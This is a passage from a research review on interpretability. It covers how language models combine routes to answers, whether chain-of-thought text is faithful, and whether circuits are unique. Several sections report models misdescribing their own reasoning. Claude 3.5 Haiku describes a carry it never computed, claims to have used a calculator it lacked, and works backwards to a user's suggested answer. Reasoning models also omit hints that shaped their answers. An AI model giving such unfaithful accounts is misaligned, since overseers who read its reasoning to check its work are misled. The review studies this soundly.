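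To see how belief affects judgements of validity, Bertolazzi and colleagues subtracted a model's average activations when it answered "invalid" from those when it answered "valid", which gave them a direction for validity. They found a direction for truth in the same way, from the model's judgements of the conclusions alone. In the two main models, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.48 to 0.64. The validity direction had a similarity of between −0.17 and 0.13 with the directions for two other judgements, including whether a request is harmful. At some late layers, adding or subtracting the truth direction reversed most judgements of validity, and the validity direction had a similar effect on judgements of truth.

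These results fit an account in which logic and belief add together, each pushing the activations along nearly the same direction, and the total determines the verdict. However, "valid" and "true" are both favourable verdicts, so the shared direction could instead represent general approval that forms after the model has assessed the argument. The overlap also can't fully explain the bias, because written reasoning greatly reduced the bias across the ten models but left the two directions about as similar as they were without it.

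The researchers then tried to separate the two judgements. They took the difference between a model's average activations on the two tasks, multiplied it by 1.5 and added it at the layer where it worked best. The bias fell from 0.348 to 0.072 in Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.213 to 0.043 in Qwen3-14B, but Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. Its errors depended much less on belief, but it made almost as many, so the intervention didn't uncover a reliable logical route that belief had been overriding.

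### Whether anything arbitrates

An arbiter would have to detect that two routes disagree and change their influence as a result, not just add up logits.

*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) looked for the source of such disagreements in four models that had stored contradictory facts. The conflicts arose in a small group of attention heads in the last few layers. The results suggest, but don't prove, that no single circuit handles all conflicts. Different circuits seem to retrieve different facts, and the prediction follows whichever circuit the prompt activates most strongly.

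Adding up the support for rival answers doesn't easily explain every case. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which an irrelevant passage disrupted recall. A model might correctly name the director of *The Dark Knight*, then fail to do so after reading a passage about medieval poetry. Across six models, this happened in over 60% of cases. The passage doesn't name a rival director, so it may weaken recall itself. It could also add support for another response, such as "the passage doesn't contain the answer", in which case addition would still explain the failure.

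*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* also compares facts that models hold with low and high certainty. When the prompt supplied one source and didn't explicitly call up the stored answer, four of five models followed the source at least 94% of the time at both levels of certainty. If support from the prompt and from stored facts simply adds, models should follow the source less often when they hold the fact with high certainty. But the rates are so close to 100% that the prompt may contribute far more than any stored fact can, which would hide this effect.

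*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) provides the best evidence for a general switch. It suggests that, in many kinds of model, a single direction in the activations may control whether the model follows the prompt or its prior knowledge. Such a direction would select a route, because it changes the balance between the two sources without favouring a particular word. The wording of the prompt could set it before either answer was ready, so it wouldn't have to detect a disagreement between them.

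The switches in Claude 3.5 Haiku also respond to cues rather than to conflict between routes. The cue is a familiar name in one case and an unfinished calculation in the other. The evidence therefore supports a process in which cues adjust the routes and the routes' outputs are added to produce the answer. None of these experiments identifies a component that compares two finished answers and chooses the better one. The lack of such a component would help explain Claude's mistake about Karpathy, where recognising his name weakened the refusal even though the paper Claude named was wrong.

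## How written reasoning relates to the internal routes

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, it answered 95. They asked how it got that, and it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, as many people learn to do at school. But the attribution graph for the 95 in this conversation contained the same features as the graph for the bare sum, and showed no carried 1.

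Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to add and to explain addition by separate processes. Training adjusted its weights in whatever way improved its predictions, which taught it to add, while it learned to explain addition by imitating people's descriptions of carrying in its training data. Its explanation therefore doesn't have to match the method it uses.

One example can show that a model's account of its method is sometimes wrong, but not how often. The explanation in this example also came after the answer, so it can't have influenced the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer and serves as input to the rest of the response, so it can be part of the computation that produces the answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it accurately describes that computation.

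### How writing a step changes the computation

A model that writes a step down can start again from its bottom layer, so it isn't limited to the steps that fit in one forward pass. If a model with $L$ layers writes $T$ tokens before its answer, the longest possible chain of dependent operations grows from $L$ layers to

$$L\,(T+1)$$

A 32-layer model can run at most 32 layers in sequence to produce its first token. After it has written ten tokens, the limit for the next one is 352. Attention can also copy activations from earlier positions, but each layer can read only what the layers below it produced. A result from the top layer can therefore return to the bottom layer only through a written token.

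Pan and colleagues review theoretical work on what models can compute by writing out steps. Some problems, such as finding whether a route connects two points in a road network, need a longer chain of dependent steps as the input grows. Under standard assumptions, a model with a fixed number of layers can't solve arbitrarily large versions of these problems if it has to answer immediately, but it can if it writes enough steps first. These proofs concern what a suitably designed network could compute, not what trained models do.

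Some trained models seem to use their text this way. Cabannes and colleagues (2024) found what they called iteration heads, which are attention heads that look back at the last written result to produce the next one. In a counting task, such a head attends to "Step 4" when the model is about to write "Step 5".

Written tokens can help even when they have no content. Pfau and colleagues (2024) replaced the reasoning steps with dots, and their models could still solve complex problems. Pan and colleagues conclude that the extra computation may matter more than the words, because every token gives the model another forward pass. But identical dots only let the model do more work in parallel, not more steps in sequence, because they can't carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom.

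### Several sources for one written word

A model that writes out its steps can still take a result from somewhere other than those steps. Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *How to think step-by-step*, found evidence of this in Llama-2 7B, an open model from 2023. They used puzzles with invented words, so stored facts would be little help. In one, tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses and Max is a lempus, and the model has to decide whether Max is bright. After six worked examples, it wrote out the chain from Max to lempus to tumpus to bright, one short sentence at a time.

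The researchers used the logit lens at ten points in each solution to find attention heads whose output favoured the correct next word. Several heads did so at once, all in the second half of the network. The researchers then traced the attention backwards to see where the word had come from.

When the model was copying a statement, the heads took the word from the question. When it had to draw a conclusion, such as that Max is a tumpus, some heads also took the word from steps the model had already written. Others took the right word from the worked examples, even though it had played a different role there and so didn't justify the conclusion. These heads became less common as the model got further through its solution.

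So the question and the written steps can both contribute to the same word. The experiment doesn't show how much each contributes, because the researchers traced the sources but didn't block them one at a time. They also left out the MLPs and studied only solutions that followed a fixed template.

Pan and colleagues combine this result with later ones and describe chain of thought as a mixture of stepwise computation, parallel shortcuts and occasional rationalisation after the fact. They cite Zhang and colleagues (2025), who studied tasks that require a model to track a changing situation. Certain neurons in the later MLPs represented the current state, and remained correct when some written steps were noisy or missing. A model can therefore hold an intermediate result in its activations that differs from the one in its text.

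### Three calculations traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues compared the text with the computation in three calculations, each time tracing where one written number came from.

In one example, the model needed the square root of 0.64. It wrote 0.8, and the attribution graph showed that it got this by finding the square root of 64, as its text implied. The researchers also varied the answer that the user suggested in the prompt. The model sometimes second-guessed itself, but it always computed the root correctly and ended with the right answer.

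Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't compute directly. It claimed to have used a calculator it didn't have, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. Lindsey and colleagues call this bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making something up without regard for the truth. They can't rule out a computation that the graph missed. For example, the cosine of a random number is most likely to be near 1 or −1, and the model could have used this to improve its guess.

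The researchers then gave the model the cosine problem again, but this time the user claimed they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model wrote 0.8 for the cosine, which it had to multiply by 5 in the next step. According to the graph, it had worked backwards, dividing the suggested 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved its response away from 0.8.

The true cosine is about 0.755 (in radians), so 0.8 could look like a rounded result. But when the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model consistently wrote steps that led to the new one.

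The 0.8 may still have affected the final answer, because later forward passes could take it as input and multiply it by 5. A written number can therefore help produce the answer even though the text misrepresents where the number came from. If an experimenter changed the 0.8 and the answer changed, that would show that the number mattered, but not that the model had worked backwards to get it.

Lindsey and colleagues call the example somewhat artificial, and they had a clear guess about what they would find. They also couldn't explain why the model used the suggestion at all, because attribution graphs don't show why the model attends to some parts of the text and not others.

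### The argument from parallel computation

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that the transformer architecture makes such mismatches likely. They start from the premise that transformers compute in parallel. They suggest that a model dividing 24 by 3 might simultaneously recall the answer, recognise it from the multiplication table and calculate it. They rely mainly on Dutta and colleagues for evidence, but the experiments on addition and two-fact questions also support the premise, at least for the models studied.

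Barez and colleagues' next premise is that a chain of thought, produced one token at a time, usually describes a single line of reasoning. They infer that it can capture at most one of the paths that led to the answer, so it will typically leave out others that mattered. They expect the problem to persist as models grow and training methods change, because larger models share the same architecture.

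A sequence of words can describe things that happened at the same time, so this inference is too strong. Claude could have written, "I estimated that the sum was near 92 and separately worked out that it ended in 5." If Lindsey and colleagues are right, it failed to do so because its training had never taught it to report its own method. Different training might then produce more accurate reports, although attempts so far have had limited success. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by Tanneru and colleagues that penalised inconsistent explanations during training. On complex problems, the models often went back to explanations that were plausible but didn't reflect what had caused the answer.

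Barez and colleagues also treat redundancy as evidence that a written step had little causal effect. In their example, a model explains that the square root of 144 is 12, and it still answers 12 after researchers delete the step "144 = 12 × 12". But deleting a step has the same weakness as ablating one of two routes when either is enough. It shows only that the model can reach the answer without the written step, so the step may still have contributed when it was there.

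How damaging an omission is depends on what faithfulness requires. Barez and colleagues set four conditions:

- Each written step affects the answer.
- The answer depends on the written reasoning, not on some hidden reason.
- The text includes every critical cause.
- The reasoning is sound.

They don't expect the text to mention every internal operation. But an account can fail the condition about critical causes even if everything it includes is accurate. If a model both recalls a square root and calculates it, but writes out only the calculation, its text is incomplete but not false.

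Barez and colleagues accept this point. They describe text that leaves out a shortcut as "lossy, not false" and consider it useful if researchers validate it. They put Claude's account of 36 + 59 in this category, but it doesn't really belong there. Claude described a carry that researchers found in neither path, so its account was false as well as incomplete.

They advise against treating written reasoning as an explanation without further checks, and this advice doesn't depend on the stronger claim about architecture. Many researchers don't follow it. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025, and found that 21.7% based a method or safety argument on the assumption that the text reflected the model's computation.

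### When the answer depends on the text

Critics of the argument from parallel computation point out that some problems need more sequential operations than one forward pass allows. To solve such a problem, a model has to pass at least some of the intermediate results through the written tokens.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether text matters more on harder problems. They took solutions in which a model had reached the right answer, changed one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. If the model ended with a wrong answer, they counted this as following the error. The table shows how often this happened:

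| Test | Gemma-2-9B-IT | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| Academic and general knowledge (MMLU) | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

Gemma's ordinary accuracy on these tests was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, so it followed errors more often on the tests where it was less accurate. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers changed numbers or operations in the maths problems but inserted false claims in the others. They therefore also tried numerical changes on harder arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard. Gemma followed 64.5% of these errors, compared with 3.9% in school maths. For Llama, the figures were about 78% and 12%.

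The automatic scoring overstated the effect on BIG-Bench Hard. In a random sample, human annotators found that Gemma had followed the error in 24% of cases, while the automatic labels gave 44%. The annotators' figure was still higher than the figures for general knowledge (15%) and school maths (0%).

These results suggest that ordinary models often ignore their written steps on easy problems and rely on them more for hard ones. The results don't show whether the original steps were faithful. As Jia and Mu point out, a model that ignores a changed step may have solved the problem internally and described its solution accurately. A model that follows a false claim may just be accepting a suggestion. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, a 2026 paper, proposes a stricter test in which researchers choose each intervention so that it should produce a particular new answer, then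 check for that answer.

The DeepSeek model, which developers had trained to reason at length, followed far fewer errors. Jia and Mu suggest that this training taught it to check its work. But the model may already have settled on an answer, because they changed steps in the solution it writes after its main reasoning. The main reasoning could also be more informative than that solution. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study by Xiong and colleagues in which models' internal drafts seemed more faithful than their visible output.

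### What reasoning models leave out

Researchers often use hints to test whether a reasoning model's text leaves out a cause of its answer. They add a suggested answer to the prompt, look for cases where the model adopts it, and check whether the written reasoning mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues did this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) gives a range of 1% to 20% for the same study, so the rate may depend heavily on which cases are included.

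Chua and Evans (2025) found a higher figure for DeepSeek-R1, which mentioned hints 59% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, which didn't have the same training in reasoning, mentioned them only 7% of the time. Training a model to reason at length may therefore make its written reasoning more complete, though DeepSeek-R1 still often left out the hint.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* also cites a comparison by Young (2026) of 12 open models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Their faithfulness scores ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and training method predicted the scores better than model size did. Parallel computation alone can't easily explain such a wide range, since all large transformers compute in parallel. The same paper cites evidence that rewarding models only for correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points without lowering accuracy.

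Hint tests cover only one kind of omission, a model's failure to mention a hint. A model that leaves out the hint may still describe the rest of its reasoning accurately, and one that mentions it may misdescribe everything else. Barez and colleagues also cite Zaman and Srivastava's warning that these tests can overstate unfaithfulness.

The early part of a long chain of written reasoning may help produce the answer, while the end only presents an answer the model has already reached. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Boppana and colleagues (2026), who found that models often keep writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. In another experiment, cited in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, changing a written step stopped affecting the answer about 70% to 85% of the way through the chain.

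Most of these tests examine only a model's inputs and outputs. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, compared the internal concepts that five models used when they answered directly with those they used when they wrote out their reasoning. The two sets generally overlapped heavily. Ablating the shared concepts lowered the probability of the answer most in the middle to late layers. The written reasoning didn't always mention the concepts that mattered most.

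## Whether a behaviour has one mechanism or many

Researchers often write about "the circuit" for a task, as though each task had only one. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, call this assumption the Functional Anisotropy Hypothesis and argue that it shapes how the field tests its methods. Some tests plant a known circuit in an artificial network and check whether a search recovers it. Others give the best score to the smallest circuit that still does the task. Both kinds of test make most sense if each task has only one circuit.

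Several groups have now found more than one circuit for the same task, but that can mean different things:

- Several circuits are active together, and each contributes to the answer in the same forward pass. The size and last-digit paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku are an example.
- Several subsets of the network would each be enough if a researcher switched off everything else.
- Several descriptions fit the same network, so two people could credit it with different algorithms and both pass the usual tests.

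Only the claim that circuits are active together is about parallel routes, and the other claims can be true even if that one is false. Suppose ten attention heads do the same job, each adding 1 logit to the right name, and the wrong name has 3.5 logits. Any four heads are then enough to produce the right answer. There are 210 such groups, and a search for circuits could return two that share no heads, even though the model has only one method.

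### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to test thousands of possible explanations. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler operations, including these two:

$$(A\lor B)\land\neg(A\land B)\qquad\text{and}\qquad(A\land\neg B)\lor(\neg A\land B)$$

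The two formulas always give the same answer but use different intermediate results. The one on the left computes whether at least one input is true and whether both are, while the one on the right computes whether only A is true and whether only B is.

The researchers ran every possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these subnetworks, they found an average of about 536 consistent ways to read its neurons as logical operations. They also started from two algorithms and searched for neurons that could hold their intermediate results. Both algorithms passed the interchange tests perfectly, and together they fitted the network in 159 ways.

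As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced this number, up to about four operations.

These counts overstate the disagreement, because one perfect circuit can contain another and differ from it only by an unnecessary connection. The result for the two algorithms is more serious, because they describe different computations on the way to the network's answer. Méloux and colleagues note that this may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that are based on different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. But it matters to someone who wants to know which intermediate results a network uses. It is unknown whether language models have this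 problem to the same degree, because nobody can list all their subnetworks.

### Two circuits that share 4.1% of their connections

Chen and colleagues looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small, using the task in which John gives an apple to Mary. Their search gives every connection an adjustable score and gradually settles which to keep. It rewards circuits that choose the right name, use few connections, and leave the rest of the model unable to do the task. After finding one circuit, the researchers ran the search again with an extra penalty for reusing its connections:

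$$\text{penalty}=\frac{w}{N}\sum_{e\in R}p_e$$

Here $R$ is the earlier circuit, $p_e$ is the probability that the search keeps connection $e$, $N$ is the number of connections in the model, and $w$ sets the penalty's weight relative to the other requirements.

The two least similar circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each under 4% of the model's total. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit chose the right name every time. They shared 96 of their 2,351 distinct connections, or 4.1%. Two random selections of the same sizes would share about 46. Without the penalty, two circuits found from different random starting points shared 18.5% of their connections. On eight other tasks, the penalty produced pairs with overlaps of 5% to 11%.

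The two circuits differ more in how their components are connected than in which components they use. Each uses around 70% of the model's components, and 64.2% of the components in at least one circuit are in both.

Chen and colleagues argue that all of their circuits are already active when the model runs normally, unlike backup heads, which take over only after damage. But their main test switches off everything outside a circuit, so it shows what each circuit can do alone, not what it contributes in the intact model.

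One of their own results is evidence against two independent routes. When they removed either circuit and left the rest of the model running, accuracy fell to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. Yet over 90% of the other circuit's connections remained. If that circuit worked independently, the model should have kept choosing the right name. Either the few shared connections are essential, or the other circuit works only when the rest of the model is switched off.

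The standard for success also affects how many circuits a search finds. Chen and colleagues count an answer as correct if the right name scores higher than the wrong one, regardless of how other words score. Using another search method, they compared circuits trained only to do the task with circuits trained to match the model's full set of next-token probabilities. The least similar pair of circuits shared 6.4% of its connections under the looser standard and 34.0% under the stricter one.

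They also give a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. A model has so many subsets of connections that some must have nearly the same total effect on the logits. If the right answer leads by enough, the small differences between these subsets won't change the answer. The proof assumes that the connections' effects roughly add up and that the reduced model's logits stay close to the original's. Neither assumption is safe when a circuit leaves out 96% of the connections.

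### Three connections that choose the right name

Twenty searches with the overlap penalty produced very different circuits, but 11 connections appeared in all of them. Those 11 alone were enough to select the right name over 90% of the time. Chen and colleagues then searched for the smallest subset of the 11 that still worked, and found three connections that selected the right name 86.7% of the time. These three run from the input to the first MLP, from there to one attention head in layer 10, and from that head to the output.

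A circuit this small probably just lowers the repeated name's score more than the other name's. The connection into the head supplies only the information the head copies, not the information that determines where it attends, so the head should attend to all earlier words about equally. Wang and colleagues, who first described the circuit in GPT-2 small, classified this head as one that lowers the scores of names. The score of a name that appears twice would then fall about twice as much, leaving the other name with the higher score. This explanation is untested. If it is right, the three connections solve the task without the steps that Wang and colleagues described, such as detecting the repeated name and moving attention away from it.

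Chen and colleagues argue that none of the three connections is indispensable, because removing any one from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher. But removing any two lowers it to about 31%. This is puzzling because the three form a single chain, and removing one already breaks it. The second removal must lower accuracy through other paths.

When the researchers banned all three connections, their search found no circuit that scored above 80% on the whole task. It succeeded only after they split the prompts by the order of the names. In one half, the right answer was always the first name mentioned, and in the other it was always the second. The split may therefore have replaced the original task with two easier ones, because a circuit could succeed on either half by outputting the name in a fixed position, without detecting which name was repeated.

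### Different circuits, same computation

Two circuits with different connections may still carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues tested this in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026). Jingcheng Niu also worked on the study by Chen and colleagues. The models had to continue a repeated sequence of unrelated words, so the right answer after "A B C D … A B C" is D.

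The researchers built prompts from four sets of words, grouped by how often the words appear in the training data, and a fifth, mixed set. The rule is the same for all five sets. The researchers ran the circuit search three times for each model and set of words, which produced 75 circuits.

The circuits showed some signs of specialising by word frequency. Those for rarer words were larger in the four bigger models, and circuits for the same frequency band were slightly more alike than circuits for different bands. In the largest model, two circuits for the same band shared 38.5% of their connections on average, compared with 36.6% for different bands. Most of the variation between circuits came from rerunning the search.

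To find out whether the differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections that appeared for every band, added those found only for one band, and tested the result on every band. The added connections helped with other bands 81% to 97% as much as with their own. If the ones found for rare words had specifically handled rare words, they would have helped mainly with those. Only 1% to 2% of these added connections turned up in all three searches for their band. Connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy in the four larger models.

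The researchers call this phantom specialisation. They also found that internal values from one band could replace those from another, and they saw the same overall pattern in a smaller study of subject-verb agreement. They think this happens because many connections can substitute for one another, so small differences in the prompts decide which ones the search keeps.

The usual way of testing circuits can hide this. Many studies list the components in a circuit and then keep all of their outgoing connections, including ones the search rejected. A circuit that seems to work may therefore be relying on connections that aren't part of it. In the Pythia models, keeping the extra connections raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

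The results show that a difference in connections between two circuits isn't enough to establish a difference in method. But they don't settle what is happening in GPT-2 small, where Chen and colleagues deliberately looked for circuits with little overlap. The average overlaps in the Pythia models were much higher, from 37% to 79%.

### From Scar to Simba

The same question arises for small groups of neurons. In its essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Goodfire gave Qwen3-32B a riddle about *The Lion King*, and the model answered "Scar", the villain. After Goodfire removed 18 neurons associated with the film, the model answered "Simba", the hero. The probability of "Scar" was 0.24 without those neurons and 0.91 when 18 random neurons were removed instead.

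This shows that the group matters, but not whether the model needs all 18 neurons or whether other neurons could have the same effect. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) studied similar groups in three smaller models. One question was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer it, a model has to identify Simba and then Scar. Yavuz replaced the values of 12 chosen neurons with their values from a simpler question about who the main character is. The model then often answered with the bridge entity, which in this example is Simba.

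Twelve neurons have 4,096 possible subsets, so Yavuz tested every one. The table counts an answer as changed if the model scored the bridge entity above the right answer:

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| All 12 neurons changed the answer | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Two subsets with no neuron in common each changed it | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Fewest neurons needed for *The Lion King* | 4 | 8 | 7 |

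Replacing 12 random neurons never changed an answer. Replacing the chosen neurons had much less effect on other questions, so they weren't simply important for every answer. But using values from an unrelated two-fact question also substantially reduced the right answer's lead, so part of the effect came from disrupting the right answer rather than supplying "Simba".

Two subsets of neurons that each change the answer aren't necessarily two mechanisms. The neurons' effects roughly added up, although combinations had somewhat less effect than the sum of their parts. If effects add exactly, two subsets that don't overlap can each change the answer only when the whole group has more than twice the effect needed. Whether such subsets exist therefore depends on how far ahead the right answer was to begin with.

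The results fit this explanation. Among questions where the full group changed the answer, separate subsets existed for 13 of the 15 where the right answer led by less than 4 logits, but for only 4 of the 13 where it led by more. This pattern needs confirmation because the study is small and Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data.

### Zero ablation and resampling

Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how much the results depend on the method researchers use to remove a component. Zero ablation removes the component's whole output, while resampling replaces it with the output from another prompt, so it removes only what differs between the two prompts.

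Yavuz asked Qwen3-0.6B for the capitals of countries, giving it two options such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm", and picked 12 neurons whose removal weakened the right answer. Setting all 12 to zero reduced the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while removing random neurons had almost no effect. The combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the neurons' individual effects, and removing the same 12 reduced the lead by 24% on new questions. By the usual standards, these neurons look like part of a circuit for recalling capitals.

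Replacing the neurons' values with values from other capital questions changed the lead by no more than about 1%. The neurons had nearly the same values whichever country the question was about, typically about 2.5 with a variation of 0.12. The answer depended on these neurons, but Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information about the particular country. Random neurons are a poor control for this, because comparing against them tests whether a group matters more than most, not whether it carries information about the question.

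Resampling has the opposite weakness. It can't detect information that both prompts share. If two capital questions both activate a signal for "the answer is a capital", swapping that signal between them changes nothing, even if the model's answer depends on it. Resampling also lets shared information flow through connections outside a circuit, so the circuit doesn't have to supply it.

The ablation method affects how unique a circuit looks, even for the same model and task. Chen and colleagues used an older search method on GPT-2 small and changed only the order in which it examined the attention heads. With resampling, the circuits had 353 connections on average, and 174 appeared in every run. With zero ablation, they had 2,195 on average, and only 302 appeared in every run.

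The choice of ablation method matters for the Pythia models too. Under resampling, connections found only for one frequency band helped that band slightly more than the others. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this advantage disappeared under zero ablation and took that as further evidence against specialisation. But zero ablation also reduced the larger models to near-chance accuracy, so any advantage would be hard to detect. Replacing outputs with their averages did less damage, and the advantage still wasn't statistically significant.

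### Different models, different methods

Different networks can solve the same task in different ways, even if each uses only one method. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues found that some small networks trained on modular addition used the Clock algorithm, which adds two angles. Others used the Pizza algorithm, which finds the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on a circle. Changing a network's design or training settings could change which algorithm it learned, and some networks ran several algorithms in parallel.

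The algorithms can be told apart because they should have different weaknesses. If the two numbers lie at angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$, their midpoint lies on the line at angle $(\alpha+\beta)/2$, at a distance from the centre of

$$\left|\cos\frac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\right|$$

The line identifies the sum, but the midpoint's distance from the centre depends on how far apart the numbers are. When they are almost opposite each other, the midpoint is close to the centre and the signal is weak. The Clock's signal doesn't weaken in this way. This difference could show up in the network's scores on different sums, but it wouldn't show up in a list of neurons.

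The evidence from language models is less clear. Chen and colleagues and Bayat Makou and colleagues compared circuits within one model at a time. Méloux and colleagues did the same for each of their small networks. In contrast, Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared three models that each use about 1 billion parameters per token. Xu grouped attention heads by the words they attended to and removed one group at a time. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the task of choosing the right name:

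| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attend to the previous word | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Attend to the repeated name | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Attend to the right name | +7 | −17 | −18 |

A different group of heads mattered most in each model. Xu also tested three other tasks, such as continuing a sequence of days or numbers, and reports that no two of the 12 combinations of task and model had the same main group with a similar effect. But heads that attend to the previous word were the most important group in five of the 12, so the differences are partly in the size of the effect. Heads with the same attention pattern can also process the information they attend to differently, so a different main group doesn't establish a different algorithm.

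Conflicting results for GPT-2 small are another reason for caution. Xu reports that the model prefers the right name only 57% of the time, while Chen and colleagues found its performance nearly perfect. The prompts differ, but they are similar enough that the gap needs an explanation.

Xu suggests that Pythia 1B has two routes to the right name, one in early layers and one in later layers. Removing the later heads that attend to either name lowered accuracy by 53 points and made the wrong name slightly more likely than the right one. Removing the early heads did more damage. If either route were enough on its own, removing one should have done little harm. The early heads could supply information that the later ones use, in which case the two groups are stages of one route. To find out, Xu would have to remove the early heads while holding the later ones at their normal values.

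### From two circuits to two routes

Researchers need to establish what information each of two circuits carries before they can show that the circuits are separate routes to an answer. In the apple-giving task, they could replace each circuit's values with those from a prompt that repeats a different name. If both circuits responded in the same way, they would probably be copies of one method. If one tracked which name was repeated and the other tracked only the order of the names, they would be better candidates for separate routes.

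Both circuits also have to contribute to the answer in the intact model. Researchers can test this by removing each one while holding the other at its normal value, and then removing both.

The strongest evidence would be a specific mistake that researchers could predict before disabling a route. One result comes close to this. When researchers disrupted Claude 3.5 Haiku's digit path, it answered 98 to 36 + 59. Researchers would have no reason to expect that number from two unrelated lists of components.

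These tests need a known case to show that they can detect a real difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues built one by training small transformers either to copy a word from the prompt or to give a memorised answer instead, depending on a cue in the prompt. In six of these models, the researchers first confirmed by ablation that copying and recall relied on different components. Their circuit search then found circuits that differed in what they did as well as in their components. But the cue determined which rule the model followed, so the experiment tests only whether the method can separate routes used on different prompts, not routes that contribute to the same answer.

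## Whether the same answer shows the same reliable process

A model that has memorised "36 + 59 = 95" and a model that can add will give the same answer to that sum, but only the second is likely to get a new sum right. Someone who wants to use a model on new questions therefore needs to know whether it is reliable, meaning that it succeeds on inputs where different routes would lead to different answers. Four kinds of change to a familiar question tend to produce such inputs:

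- Altered numbers make a stored answer wrong, while a correct calculation still works.
- Unfamiliar wording can defeat a method that depends on particular phrases.
- Counterfactual rules make habit and rule disagree. In an example from *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025), 14 + 57 is 73 in base 8, because 4 + 7 makes one eight with three left over. A model that ignores the change of base answers 71.
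- Longer problems can need more steps than a model can take, or go beyond the range its heuristics cover.

A model can handle one of these changes and fail on another, so any claim that it is reliable has to specify a range of inputs.

### Why familiar questions can't separate a rule from recall

A model that has stored the answers to all 100 questions in a test scores 100%, and so does a model that works every answer out. The score doesn't show which method a model used, because both methods give the same answers to those questions.

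New questions don't fully solve this problem. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways training data can spoil a test. In the more severe one, the training data contains the test questions or near copies, so the model can recite the answers. In the other, the model has seen many questions of the same type. A model that has seen three school maths problems may have to reason through the fourth. After 10,000, it may solve the next by completing a familiar pattern, which the paper compares to muscle memory. The same question can therefore test reasoning in one model and association in another, depending on their training data.

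### The first tests with altered questions

In 2023, Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 and other models familiar tasks under altered rules, such as addition in base 9 (*Reasoning or Reciting?*). The models had some success but did substantially worse than on the standard tasks, so part of their skill seemed to depend on the familiar version. They may still have had a general procedure, since people who understand place value also make more mistakes in base 9.

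A year later, Mirzadeh and colleagues introduced GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in school maths problems. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K into templates and generated 50 variants of each. All 25 models they tested tended to do worse on the variants, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. In a harder version, adding one clause to a problem cut accuracy by up to 65%.

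Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the main test on 20 of the original models, all open and with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Variants of one question tend to be easy or hard together, so 5,000 variants are much weaker evidence than 5,000 unrelated questions. When they accounted for this, only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change in accuracy. But with only 100 original questions, a real drop of a few points could easily go undetected.

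The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, which Mirzadeh and colleagues had not recognised as a problem. After allowing for the size of the numbers, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight remaining models. Some models may therefore have chosen the right calculation and then got the arithmetic wrong.

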